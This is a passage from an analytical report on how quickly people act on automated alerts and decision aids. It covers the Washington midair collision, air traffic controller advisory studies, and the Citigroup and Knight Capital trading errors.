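The table combines the NTSB's timings from the final report, Homendy's testimony and Soper's presentation.

| Time before collision | Event |
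|---|---|
| About 2 min | The controller tells the helicopter about the jet. The helicopter's instructor pilot says he has it in sight and asks for visual separation, which the controller approves. |
| 26 s | The conflict alert activates, with the aircraft 1.6 miles apart. |
| 20 s | The controller asks the helicopter whether it has the jet in sight. |
| 19 s | The jet's own collision warning system announces "Traffic, traffic". |
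| 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. |
| 6 s | The instructor tells the helicopter's pilot to move left. |
| 1 s | The jet's crew see the helicopter and react. |

The instructor had probably identified the wrong aircraft. Five airplanes were approaching from the south in the dark, and at that distance each was only a point of light. The controller's first message had said the jet was circling to runway 33, but poor reception cut out the word "circling". Seventeen seconds before the collision, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the part of the controller's message telling the crew to pass behind the jet. The instructor again said he had the aircraft in sight, and the controller again approved visual separation. The controller was speaking to the crew of another airliner when the helicopter and the jet collided,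 killing all 67 people aboard.

The controller took about six seconds to respond to the alert. According to Homendy's testimony, this slight delay occurred because the controller was finishing a message to another helicopter when the alert activated, and then waited for its reply. That explanation makes it unlikely that distrust of the alert caused the delay. Six seconds also seems quick compared with the results of a study cited in the testimony, in which expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds.

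It is less clear whether the alert made him act sooner. He recalled noticing the conflict during his normal scan, but he also said that after the alert activated, he saw the helicopter was "way closer" to the jet than it should have been. Without the alert, he might have spotted the problem at the same moment or much later.

The controller first checked the alert by asking the helicopter's crew whether they had the jet in sight. Such a check is quick and usually reassuring, but this time the crew's answer was wrong. His question may also have misled the jet's crew, who could hear him but not the helicopter's crew. If they were listening, they would have heard him ask it, tell the helicopter to pass behind them and then approve visual separation, all of which suggested that the helicopter was avoiding them.

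### The missing safety alert

FAA rules required a different response. When a controller recognises that two aircraft are unsafely close, issuing a safety alert becomes a first priority. This is a spoken warning to a pilot, unlike the conflict alert, which the software gives the controller. The controller tells the pilot where the other aircraft is and, if feasible, to turn, climb or descend "immediately".

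The controller did not issue a safety alert to either crew. The NTSB concluded that if he had given one crew a standard alert with the other aircraft's position and a specific instruction, that crew could have acted immediately to avoid the collision.

The timing makes this plausible. If he had used his first transmission for a five-second safety alert, about 15 seconds would have remained. If the pilot had taken five seconds to react, ten seconds of steady climb at 1,500 feet a minute would have added 250 feet of separation. The actual gain would have been smaller because the manoeuvre would have taken a moment to begin. Warning the jet would also have avoided the problem of the helicopter's blocked reception.

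The NTSB attributed the controller's choice of words to his workload. Asking whether the helicopter crew had the jet in sight took less thought than working out a clock position, a distance and a safe manoeuvre. The conflict alert signalled only a possible conflict. Unlike software that proposes a manoeuvre, it left him to work out the rest at the busiest moment of his shift.

Two other people in the tower might have helped. The assistant controller heard the alert, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing. The NTSB concluded that she should have been watching the aircraft instead. The supervisor did not recall the alert at all. The NTSB attributed his reduced alertness to complacency and more than two hours in the position without a break, so his failure to recall the alert may not be a sign of alert fatigue.

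### What the NTSB said about nuisance alerts

The NTSB's statement of probable cause begins with the placement of the helicopter route and the FAA's failure to act on warnings about it, followed by overreliance on visual separation. The NTSB attributes the missing safety alerts to the tower team's loss of situation awareness and degraded performance, which it attributes in turn to the high workload of the combined positions and the lack of a process for assessing risks as they arose. It also lists the limits of the warning systems on board the aircraft as a contributing factor. It did not attribute the collision to alert fatigue, and neither the probable cause nor the contributing factors mention nuisance conflict alerts.

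Nuisance alerts were nevertheless common in the tower. Controllers told investigators that they often got alerts for aircraft on diverging paths, and that alerts continued after they had dealt with a conflict. The tone is audible in 18 of the controller's transmissions during the last half hour, though some of these captured the same continuing alert. Radar replays show five separate activations in the last 18 minutes, or about 17 an hour, which is similar to the rate of monitor alarms per nurse in the larger Swedish emergency departments.

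The testimony infers from Allendoerfer's figures that high nuisance rates "may desensitize controllers". Wilson (2026) also called desensitisation a concern in her presentation to the board, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*. Both describe a risk, but neither says that desensitisation caused this controller's response. The inference is also weaker than it sounds, because Allendoerfer's figures measure how often alerts are unneeded, and Wickens and colleagues looked for slower responses but did not find them.

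Every conflict alert looks and sounds the same, so the controller has to work out how serious each one is. The NTSB formally concluded that clearer cues about severity would reduce this mental load and would probably speed up the response to the most critical alerts. This mental load corresponds to the verification burden described for other aids.

The controller had probably learned to trust visual separation rather than the alert. From October 2021 to December 2024, airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically an average of 390 times a month, or about 15,000 times in all, without a collision. The NTSB thinks this record led controllers to expect that a pilot who reported traffic in sight would stay clear. A controller with that expectation could treat an accurate conflict alert as a problem the pilot was already handling.

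### Warnings withheld from the jet's crew

Nuisance alerts more clearly influenced the design of the jet's own equipment. Its traffic alert and collision avoidance system has two levels of warning: a traffic advisory, which prompts pilots to look for another aircraft, and a resolution advisory, which directs them to climb or descend. The airline's pilots were trained to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicted with the controller's instructions.

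The jet's crew got the traffic advisory 19 seconds before the collision, but airline rules barred them from manoeuvring on a traffic advisory alone. The system could not give a resolution advisory because it suppresses them below 900 feet during descent, and the jet was at about 450 feet. The designers had chosen that limit partly to avoid nuisance warnings during normal approaches, given the technology of the time.

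The NTSB simulated the collision with a newer system, ACAS Xa, which would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds sooner. When investigators also lowered the altitude limit for resolution advisories to 300 feet, the risk of a near miss or collision fell by more than 90%. That limit may not be right everywhere, since it could add resolution advisories during difficult landings, and ground receivers already recorded about 15 a month near the airport. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to evaluate the change before requiring it.

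The wording of a warning can also save time. "Traffic, traffic" gives no direction, so pilots have to look down at a display before they know where to look outside. In another NTSB simulation, an alert based on aircraft position broadcasts would have sounded 59 seconds before the collision and announced that the traffic was ahead, low, three miles away and descending. A second alert would have followed 35 seconds before the collision. The crew could have immediately begun searching in the right direction, though picking out a helicopter against the city's lights would still have been hard.

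The helicopter crew had tablets with an app that could have warned them 48 seconds before impact. But the tablets were not connected to the crew's helmets, so nobody could have heard an audio alert over the noise of the helicopter. Pilots on these routes did not usually watch the tablets either, because flying low at night took too much attention.

### Changes to the alerts

The NTSB issued 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, according to its summary, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). In two of them, the NTSB recommends that the FAA make conflict alerts reflect the severity of the conflict and then train controllers to use the new version. Others would limit how long supervisors work without a break, give them a tool for assessing risk and require a written reason whenever a tower combines another position with the one that controls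 landings and take-offs.

An FAA manager told the NTSB's hearing that improvements to the alert software are available that would give each of its three conflict-detection algorithms a different colour or sound. This would help, but controllers would still need to know how severe the danger is. Two aircraft already close together may be moving apart, while two still a mile apart may be seconds from collision. A severity level would need to combine the time left with the predicted distance between the aircraft. The FAA could test one by replaying the tower's old alerts and counting how many others would have ranked as high as the one on 29 January.

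Machine learning might also improve the predictions. A model that used the jet's planned circling approach to runway 33 could predict its turn, and could filter out many pairs of aircraft whose normal routes diverge. It might then give a longer warning with fewer false alerts. But we can't judge such a model's accuracy from the conflict alert's record, and training it would be difficult. Only 5% to 7% of arrivals from the south landed on runway 33 in the year before the collision. A model trained to predict collisions from 15,000 close encounters, none of which ended in a collision, could easily learn to classify such encounters as safe.

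The lessons about people probably transfer better. A controller in the middle of a radio exchange cannot act on a learned alert any sooner than on a rule-based one. If the alert includes no instruction to pass on, the controller also has to compose one under the same pressure.

The FAA quickly changed the airspace itself. In March 2025 it removed the stretch of helicopter route beside the airport from its charts, going beyond what the NTSB had urgently recommended. It also cut arrivals on the main runway from 36 to 30 an hour when the weather is good and aircraft land from the south. These changes reduce both the danger and the controllers' workload without relying on a better alert.

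The response to the other recommendations has been more mixed. In September 2026, the NTSB rated the FAA's answers to 11 of the 33 as unacceptable (Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are 'unacceptable'*). It is unclear whether the 11 include the answer to either recommendation on conflict alerts. They include the FAA's position on requiring aircraft to carry ADS-B In, the equipment that receives other aircraft's position broadcasts (also reported by Ryan (2026), in *NTSB*). A senior FAA official had said at the NTSB's hearing that the agency supported such a requirement, but by September it had not agreed to impose one.

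## Computed solutions for air traffic controllers

In Washington, the conflict alert warned of a danger, but the controller had to work out what to tell the pilots. Software that also proposes a manoeuvre could save that work, but the controller has to check the proposal before passing it on. The US Transportation Department's Volpe Center timed this in the early 1990s, using fixed-rule software called Conflict Resolution Advisory, which calculated at most one solution per alert.

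### Reading and checking a solution

The solution appeared as text in a list on the radar display. For example, "UAL202 R30" meant that United flight 202 should turn right by 30 degrees. To use it, a controller had to notice the message, look away from the aircraft, read the line and understand which aircraft should do what. The controller then had to check that the turn would end the conflict without causing another, or sending the aircraft into a storm or restricted airspace, neither of which the software took into account. Only then could the controller accept the solution and radio the pilot.

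*Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype* (Cardosi, Warner and colleagues, 1992) simulated busy en route sectors around Dallas. In one week, three controllers could use or ignore the software's advice on resolving conflicts. They issued the proposed manoeuvre only 16 times in about 300 alerts, and usually solved the conflict first and read the message afterwards if they had time. The next week, three other controllers had to read each message aloud and say whether the solution was acceptable. *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 1992) repeated this with eight controllers and an improved version of the software.

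| | Prototype, optional | Prototype, told to evaluate | Improved version, told to evaluate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Conflict alerts | about 300 | 358 | 1,411 |
| Accepted solutions timed | 14 | 85 | 156 |
| Mean time to accept | 18.4 s | 12.7 s | 17.7 s |
| Median | 16.7 s | 11 s | 16 s |
| Slowest 5% took at least | – | 26 s | 30 s |

When controllers had to evaluate the advice, timing stopped when they began to say that the solution would work. These times are probably somewhat longer than they would be in real use, because most people read faster silently than aloud. The times also exclude every solution that a controller rejected.

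The improved version may have been slower because the controllers were busier and had less reason to look at the list, which had no solution for 53% of the alerts. But the controllers made fewer mistakes with it, misreading or misstating 2% of the solutions they evaluated, compared with 16% for the prototype. Cardosi and colleagues attribute this partly to a clearer display and partly to the extra time.

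Controllers rejected about a quarter of the solutions they evaluated. If they then had to find a solution on their own after each rejection, the prototype would save time only if finding one unaided took more than about 18 seconds, and the improved version only if it took more than 24. Neither test measured how long controllers took without the aid, so we can't tell whether either version saved time overall.

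The delay also made the advice worse. To calculate a turn, the software had to predict where the aircraft would be when the pilot began to turn, so its designers had to allow time for the controller and pilot to act. After the prototype test, they raised this allowance from 24 seconds to 40. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers five nautical miles in 40 seconds, which equals the usual minimum horizontal separation en route. The longer allowance left fewer workable solutions. This and an increase in uncontrolled aircraft in the simulation helped raise the share of alerts for which controllers reported no solution from 11% to 28%. Response times were slower with the improved version and suggested an allowance of 49 seconds, which would have ruled out even more solutions.

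Radio recordings showed that controllers and pilots took another 11 seconds on average to give and acknowledge an instruction. This brought the average total to about 24 seconds with the prototype and 29 with the improved version. In Washington, the aircraft collided 26 seconds after the alert, and they would also have needed time to move apart. Advice that took this long to check would probably have come too late, although a modern display could be quicker to read.

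Six of the eight controllers said they would not use the improved version as it was, because it was not reliable enough. Controllers also objected that evaluating a message in a crisis took time they could better spend finding their own solution.

### Solving conflicts minutes ahead

The FAA later tested a different aid under the same name. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Conflict Resolution Advisories in the En Route Domain* (2013), Hah, Willems and colleagues had 12 controllers work in pairs. The radar controller in each pair dealt mainly with immediate conflicts, while the associate could plan further ahead. When either controller clicked on an aircraft to change its altitude, for instance, a menu showed ranked solutions. The software looked for conflicts up to ten minutes ahead.

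The researchers also ran the traffic with no one separating the aircraft and found 26 pairs that would come too close. The first two rows of the table cover the 22 pairs that always needed a controller to intervene.

| | No advice | Associate had advice | Both had advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First command to change an aircraft's path, after the first handover request | 10.3 min | 7.7 min | 8.3 min |
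| Time left before the expected loss of separation, at the latest command | 6.4 min | 9.0 min | 8.5 min |
| Expected conflicts that triggered an alert within 6 minutes and 6 nautical miles | 62% | 24% | 23% |

Controllers with the aid acted about two minutes sooner, and their reported workload did not change. There is little sign that they acted sooner by moving aircraft that did not need to move. The total number of commands did not differ significantly, nor did the time or distance aircraft flew in the sector.

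This is consistent with the Volpe result because the two measures start at different points. Cardosi and colleagues measured time from when a solution appeared. Hah and colleagues measured it from when a neighbouring sector first asked to hand over one of the aircraft, often long before anyone looked at a solution. A controller could spend 18 seconds checking advice and still act two minutes sooner if the aid drew attention to the conflict early enough. Those 18 seconds matter little when two aircraft are nine minutes from coming too close, but they take up most of the available time when only half a minute is left.

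The later experiment's closest measure of checking time is how long the menus were in use. Associates spent 5.4 seconds on each menu with advice and 4.0 seconds without it. For radar controllers the times were 4.4 and 3.5 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra time is small, about a second, partly because the advice appeared in a menu that the controller was already using to enter an instruction.

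Bad advice took controllers longer to handle. Westbound and eastbound aircraft normally fly at different altitudes, but the software ignored this rule and sometimes proposed the wrong altitude. In one timed case, the controller needed 32 seconds to reject the proposed altitude, choose another and send it. The researchers estimated that a correct proposal would have saved about 20 of those seconds. Some controllers also found the aid less useful when they were very busy, much as the Volpe controllers had.

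It is unclear how much of the two-minute gain came from the proposed solutions, because Hah and colleagues had not analysed whether controllers chose them from the menus. The menus also gave extra information about each conflict, which controllers may have used to plan their own manoeuvres. The two experiments therefore do not show whether using a computed solution is quicker than working one out, but the later one is good evidence that early conflict information and advice together can get controllers to act sooner.

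### Where the warning appears

Where the software shows its output also affects how soon a controller uses it. *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation* (Willems, Masalonis and colleagues, 2016) tested a conflict probe, which compares aircraft's predicted paths and warns of conflicts minutes ahead but doesn't propose a solution. Eight controllers each worked a sector alone, with the alerts shown either only on the associate's display or also on the main radar display.

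Controllers used the probe only when its alerts were on the radar display. Showing alerts there cut the average time they took to correct a poor altitude instruction by more than half. This fits the Volpe controllers' complaint about looking away from the aircraft to read a list. Putting a warning where the controller is already looking may save more time than making it slightly more accurate.

However, observers thought the controllers were less aware of the traffic when the alerts were on the radar display, because they reacted to the software instead of finding conflicts themselves. A controller who works this way could be slower to notice a conflict the software misses. The controllers also disliked yellow alerts, which warned of aircraft that might pass too close but were not on a direct course to do so.

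The experiment was meant to show how reliable the alerts had to be, but setup errors kept the reliability settings from varying as planned. Only six of each controller's 12 runs went mostly as intended. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about the position of the alerts than about how many false alerts controllers will tolerate.

### Advice that matches the controller's own plan

A solution should be quicker to check if the controller was already thinking of it. Westin tested this in *Strategic Conformance* (2017) with sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, who first solved a set of simulated conflicts by hand. Weeks later they saw the same conflicts, rotated and renamed to look new, with what they believed was a computer's advice. Half of the proposals were actually replays of the controller's own solutions, and the rest were a colleague's different but workable solutions.

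| | Own solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Mean time to respond | 4.9 s | 5.9 s |
| Mean time when accepted | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Mean time when rejected | 6.0 s | 7.2 s |

A controller who already has a plan can compare the advice with it and accept a match. An unfamiliar solution takes more work, because the controller has to imagine the new paths and check them for conflicts with other traffic. Westin did not measure how the controllers checked the advice, but the one-second difference is consistent with this explanation.

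The higher acceptance rate could save more time than the faster response. If a controller who rejects the advice needs another 20 seconds to find a solution, the average total is 9.9 seconds with the controller's own solutions and 14.6 seconds with a colleague's. Fewer rejections account for 3.7 of the 4.7 seconds saved.

These response times are much shorter than the Volpe ones, but the tasks were very different. Westin's controllers saw the proposed turn or speed drawn on the display, and had a tool that marked which headings were safe. They had only 15 seconds to respond, and the traffic moved at four times its normal speed. They had been told that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. They therefore had much less need to check whether the advice was safe, which is the most important part of the job in real traffic.

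Controllers accepted 75% of all advice in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic. Westin suggests that time pressure may have kept them from evaluating it fully, as in the experiments with hurried game players. If so, some of the time they saved came from checking the advice less.

Advice that matches the controller's plan may add very little, because a controller who can recognise a solution as their own has already done most of the work of finding it. The aid can still save the time it takes to enter the instruction, but it cannot speed up a decision the controller has already made. The Copenhagen alerts may have had the same problem.

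Advice that matches a controller's own way of solving conflicts can also repeat the controller's mistakes. Suppose a controller's first plan overlooks a third aircraft in five of every 100 conflicts. An aid that imitates the controller perfectly will propose the same bad plan in all five, and the agreement will make the plan look safer. If imitation saves one second per conflict, it saves 100 seconds in total. An independent aid might expose the five mistakes, which is probably worth far more. Westin warns that personalised advice can increase trust and acceptance regardless of how well the system performs.

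Imitating a controller perfectly would be difficult anyway, because controllers rejected a quarter of their own earlier solutions. In a later analysis, Westin found that they were fairly consistent in their general approach, such as whether to send one aircraft in front of or behind another, but not in details such as the exact heading. They also disagreed with one another. Software that learned from many controllers' decisions would therefore often propose solutions that the controller using it would not have chosen, even if both solutions were safe.

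Two smaller experiments looked for other ways to make advice more acceptable. In one, five controllers said they slightly preferred advice from a human to advice from a computer, but this preference did not affect what they did in the simulation. In the other, nine trainees understood a display better when it showed more about how the conflicting aircraft were related. The trainees accepted their own solutions only slightly more often than other people's, so the effect found at Shannon may be weaker elsewhere.

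### Machine learning in live air traffic control

Machine-learning tools are entering air traffic control, but there appear to be no published measurements of how long controllers take to check the tools' advice. In September 2026, TechSpot's *Air traffic control assisted by AI could arrive as soon as next week* reported that US officials aimed to launch an AI tool in Washington within days. Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman, was sceptical but said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*). The head of Air Space Intelligence, which is building the software, has also tried to address public anxiety about it (Rose, 2026, *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*).

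The time staff have to check a tool's proposal depends on how far ahead the tool works. They could spend several minutes on a proposal for traffic that is an hour away. A proposal for two aircraft already on a collision course would have to be much quicker to check than the Volpe messages were.

Britain's Project Bluebird is developing AI agents trained on real-world traffic scenarios. Its partners are the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the country's main air traffic control company. NATS's *Project Bluebird* describes the aim as helping controllers manage growing demand. According to Aerospace America, the partners planned a 2026 experiment in which an agent would receive real-time aircraft information, and they want to compare the best agents with human controllers.

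Such a comparison could show whether an agent finds good solutions sooner than a controller does. This would be useful, but it is the same kind of evidence as the Copenhagen model's results on recorded calls. To find out whether the agent's advice saves time, the researchers would have to measure how long controllers take to issue a safe instruction in a realistic simulation, with and without the advice.

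## The 711 warnings on a Citigroup trading desk

The Volpe controllers objected that evaluating a message in a crisis took too long. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based brokerage got past 711 warnings in about 40 seconds or less, then mistakenly sold $1.4 billion of shares. The warnings came from fixed limits rather than machine learning.

Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority oversees how firms behave in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks and large investment firms. Their *Final Notices* (2024) give unusually exact times for what happened.

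### From the typing error to the cancellation

The trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the software created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

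The trader checked the size, but only in a field that was supposed to multiply the units by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that monitors the firm's own algorithmic orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave. |
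| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket. |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings. The trader overrides those that allow it, then clicks OK on a second pop-up. |
| 08:56:40 | Orders start to reach an algorithm, which begins selling. The monitoring desk gets 284 alerts in six seconds. |
| By about 09:02 | An index of European shares is just over 4% below its previous close. |
| 09:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position in a separate risk system. |
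| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the orders. |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the monitoring desk about the orders. |

The order system had two kinds of limit. A hard block stopped an order, and the trader could not override it. A soft block held the order and warned the trader, who could override the warning. Of the 711 warnings, 65 came from hard blocks and 646 from soft ones.

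| | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | 58 | $248 billion |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets stopped | 7 | $7 billion |
| The algorithm received | 284 | $189 billion |
| Other controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |

The algorithm was set to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which probably limited the damage. By the time the trader cancelled, it had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of what it had received. Citigroup lost $48 million.

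### The missing total

The first pop-up showed 18 lines at a time, so the whole list filled 40 screens. Reading it at one line a second would have taken almost 12 minutes. But the trader could choose "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down, and the Prudential Regulation Authority found that traders could click through such pop-ups "with ease".

Most of the warnings were for orders in one company's shares that were worth more than $50 million or were too large compared with the usual daily trading in those shares. These warnings were correct, but the mistake was in the size of the whole basket, so a single line giving the total would have been more useful to the trader than all 711 warnings. A separate soft block applied to baskets worth more than $100 million, but its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing market data, showed only that the total "cannot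 be found".

It might not have been enough, though. The second pop-up, headed "Final Trade Confirmation", did show a total of about $196 billion for the orders that had passed the hard blocks. That was nearly 3,400 times what the trader meant to sell, and the trader clicked OK. Neither regulator explains why the trader did not take in the number.

Habit may explain why the trader dismissed the warnings. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that turned out to signal a software fault, and said that traders often got it because of problems with market data and price limits. Two internal reviews that year found that managers of a related business were not monitoring traders' overrides of soft blocks, including in the same order system. *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the one-click override may have trained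 traders to dismiss warnings without reading them. This would be a form of alert fatigue, but the regulators do not report how many warnings the trader had seen before this incident or how many of those mattered.

The length of the list was a clue that the basket was wrong. A correct $58 million basket would have averaged about $170,000 per order, far below the $50 million limit, so it should have set off few warnings about order size. Someone who sees only the first 18 lines may not realise there are hundreds more.

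### When a delay is useful

The FCA wrote that well-designed pop-ups let traders "pause, reflect and appropriately review" an order before placing it. A pause would have done little harm here because the sale was meant to take all day. This pop-up would have scored well in an evaluation that only timed how quickly traders got past it.

Suppose a desk enters 20 unusually large baskets a day, and the software makes the trader type out the total value of each before sending it. At 30 seconds each, this adds ten minutes a day, or about 420 hours over ten years. If it prevents one $48 million loss in that time, it saves about $115,000 per hour of delay. Even with a one-in-ten chance of preventing that loss, it would save an average of $11,500 per hour, probably well above the cost of the trader's time. The pause would have to stay rare, however, or traders could start typing the total as automatically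 as they click OK.

A full block would have been safer still, and would not have slowed ordinary orders. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard limit on the total value of a basket since May 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The FCA concluded that a similar block would have prevented the incident. Citigroup added one for the European desk 11 days after the incident. It also cut the hard limit for a single order from $2 billion to $250 million. The 291 orders that got through under the old limit had averaged about $670 million each.

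A hard block takes the decision away from the trader, so strictly speaking it is not a decision aid. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, calls hard blocks mandatory for firms that trade by algorithm and strongly recommends soft ones. ESMA adds that a limit the trader or the desk can override is not a hard block, and that risk and compliance staff should be involved in any change to the limits.

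With a forced delay, a trader with a genuine order above the limit may have to wait while prices move, but holding an order for a few minutes is usually much safer than sending one thousands of times too large. The same design would be dangerous in a dispatch centre, where a patient could die while software held back the ambulance until somebody reviewed the call. A forced delay makes sense when waiting does little harm and a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse.

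### Slow responses to fast alerts

Citigroup lost an average of about $3.5 million for each minute that the orders were live. If the algorithm sold at a steady rate, cancelling after two minutes would have prevented about $1.2 billion of the $1.4 billion in sales.

The monitoring desk had the information it needed within seconds. Each of its 284 alerts reported an order worth more than $25 million, and the screen showed that all came from one desk and one trader. But the people covering that morning normally monitored orders from outside clients. As prices fell, they answered clients' questions about the fall, phoned trading desks and searched newswires for the cause. They did not connect the fall to the alerts on their own system, and learned of the firm's role from a senior manager after the trader had cancelled.

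The second monitoring team, by contrast, saw too few alerts. Its software showed only eight of the 234 alerts about suspended orders and filtered out the rest. Filtering makes a list quicker to read, but here the number of alerts was one of the clearest signs of how serious the error was. A single message that grouped the alerts and added up their value would have been quick to read and hard to mistake for a routine problem. The team emailed 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

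The order of alerts also mattered in an earlier incident. In May 2018, an exchange rejected a Citigroup client's matching orders to buy and sell the same shares because the orders were too large. The monitoring software did not rank alerts by size or urgency, and staff worked through them in sequence. They resubmitted part of the purchase before the closing auction, but did not see the alert about the sale until the auction was over. The unbalanced purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

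One automatic control was also weaker than it should have been. It suspended trading in a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised the limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the trader's orders. Loosening a control during a surge can be sensible, as when Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, but someone has to be responsible for restoring it.

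The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling. The FCA (2024) said the firm's monitoring was "too slow to escalate internal alerts about the erroneous trades".

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Ten years earlier, the American broker Knight Capital had almost an hour and a half of warning before a much larger loss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). When Knight installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges, a technician missed one. That server still held a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

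At about 8:01 am on 1 August 2012, Knight's systems began sending automated emails that named the order router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented what followed if it had included them in its monitoring.

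When the market opened, the eighth server started placing orders and kept placing them after it had bought or sold enough to fill customers' requests. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

The SEC does not say how many similar messages Knight's staff received on a normal day, so we can't tell how much work it would have taken to notice the emails that, in hindsight, mattered. The warnings at Citigroup at least reached the person who could cancel the order, whereas Knight's went to a group in which nobody had the job of acting on them, like the kidney alert that appeared to seven clinicians per patient.

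Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened, but the account combined positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the large ones came from. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool raised no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, which staff had to know by heart. The tool was also a clear case of clumsy automation, because it fell behind when trading volume was high, which made its reports inaccurate that morning.

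Knight's technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This reactivated Power Peg on those servers too and made the problem worse. Disconnecting the router first would have given them time to diagnose the fault safely, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. Customers' orders would have had to wait or go elsewhere, which would almost certainly have cost far less than $10 million a minute.

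Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, according to the SEC (2013).

### The five-second rule

EU law sets a time limit for software to raise an alert, but not for people to respond to it. Article 16 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time, with alerts "within five seconds after the relevant event". Trading venues have the same limit for their alerts, according to the FCA's *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*.

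Article 16 requires only that the people who receive the alerts respond "in a timely manner" and that the firm have a process for acting "as soon as possible". It sets no specific time limit in seconds or minutes. It also does not limit how many alerts one person must handle, or require software to group alerts with a common cause. A system that sends 284 separate alerts to a busy desk can comply with the five-second limit.

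People took far longer to respond in each of these incidents. The Citigroup trader cancelled 13 minutes and 50 seconds after the orders began to reach the algorithm. In another incident in May 2021, a Citigroup software fault sent an exchange about 600 orders a second. The exchange noticed the problem at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff stopped the orders by 14:45. Citigroup's own monitoring raised no alert because the same fault had switched off the relevant control. Cutting the limit for alerts from five seconds to one would save at most four seconds out of delays like these.

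Leaving out a deadline for staff is defensible because some alerts take longer to investigate than others, and a fixed limit could push people to cancel genuine orders without checking them. Article 16 does require firms to test periodically whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency. A firm could extend this test by putting a harmless fake error into its monitoring system and timing how long someone takes to give the instruction to cancel.

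### AI aids for traders

There is little direct evidence on whether AI aids make professional traders faster or slower. The incidents at Citigroup and Knight both involved rule-based systems, so they cannot show how long traders take to check an AI's advice. Their lessons about long lists of warnings and messages assigned to no one probably apply to AI alerts too.

Some indirect evidence suggests that language models save investors time. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume dropped markedly during ChatGPT outages, especially for companies with recent news. If investors could have processed the news just as quickly without ChatGPT, they would have had little reason to trade less. But trading volume does not show how long investors spent checking ChatGPT's output, or whether the trades they skipped would have been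 good.

Checking the AI's output may be a substantial part of the work. In live tests of stock predictions, *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) found recurring errors in how the models retrieved data, interpreted financial information and did calculations. It concluded that reliable results require structured prompts and human oversight, and warned that inexperienced investors may miss subtle errors. Such errors could take much longer to find than the one at Citigroup, which the trader could have caught by looking at another field.

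The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) gives no response times for live trading alerts. The FCA examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that all had adequate controls on orders before they reach the market. At some firms, a few staff had to handle many alerts about possible market abuse, and investigations took longer where there were no formal procedures. Those alerts concern suspected misconduct, which is less urgent than a runaway order.

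The EU's monitoring rules may not cover an AI adviser. According to ESMA, software that only tells a trader about an investment opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading unless the trader uses an algorithm to carry out the order. Most professional trading now involves algorithms at some stage, so the resulting order would usually pass through a monitored system, but that system would not record the time the trader spent reading and checking the advice.

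A language model could probably summarize the 711 warnings in one sentence, that the basket was thousands of times larger than the desk's usual orders. A fixed rule could do the same if it used the correct total from elsewhere on the screen. But the Citigroup trader clicked OK on a box that showed $196 billion, so the system should also have a hard block, even if the summary is very clear.

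## How to count time in an evaluation

Regulators could reconstruct the 14 minutes it took to stop Citigroup's mistaken sale because the firm's systems had logged each step. A dispatch centre or hospital can use similar logs to find out whether an aid saves time, but it must first decide which interval to measure, in which cases, and how much delay it would accept.

### Starting and stopping the clock

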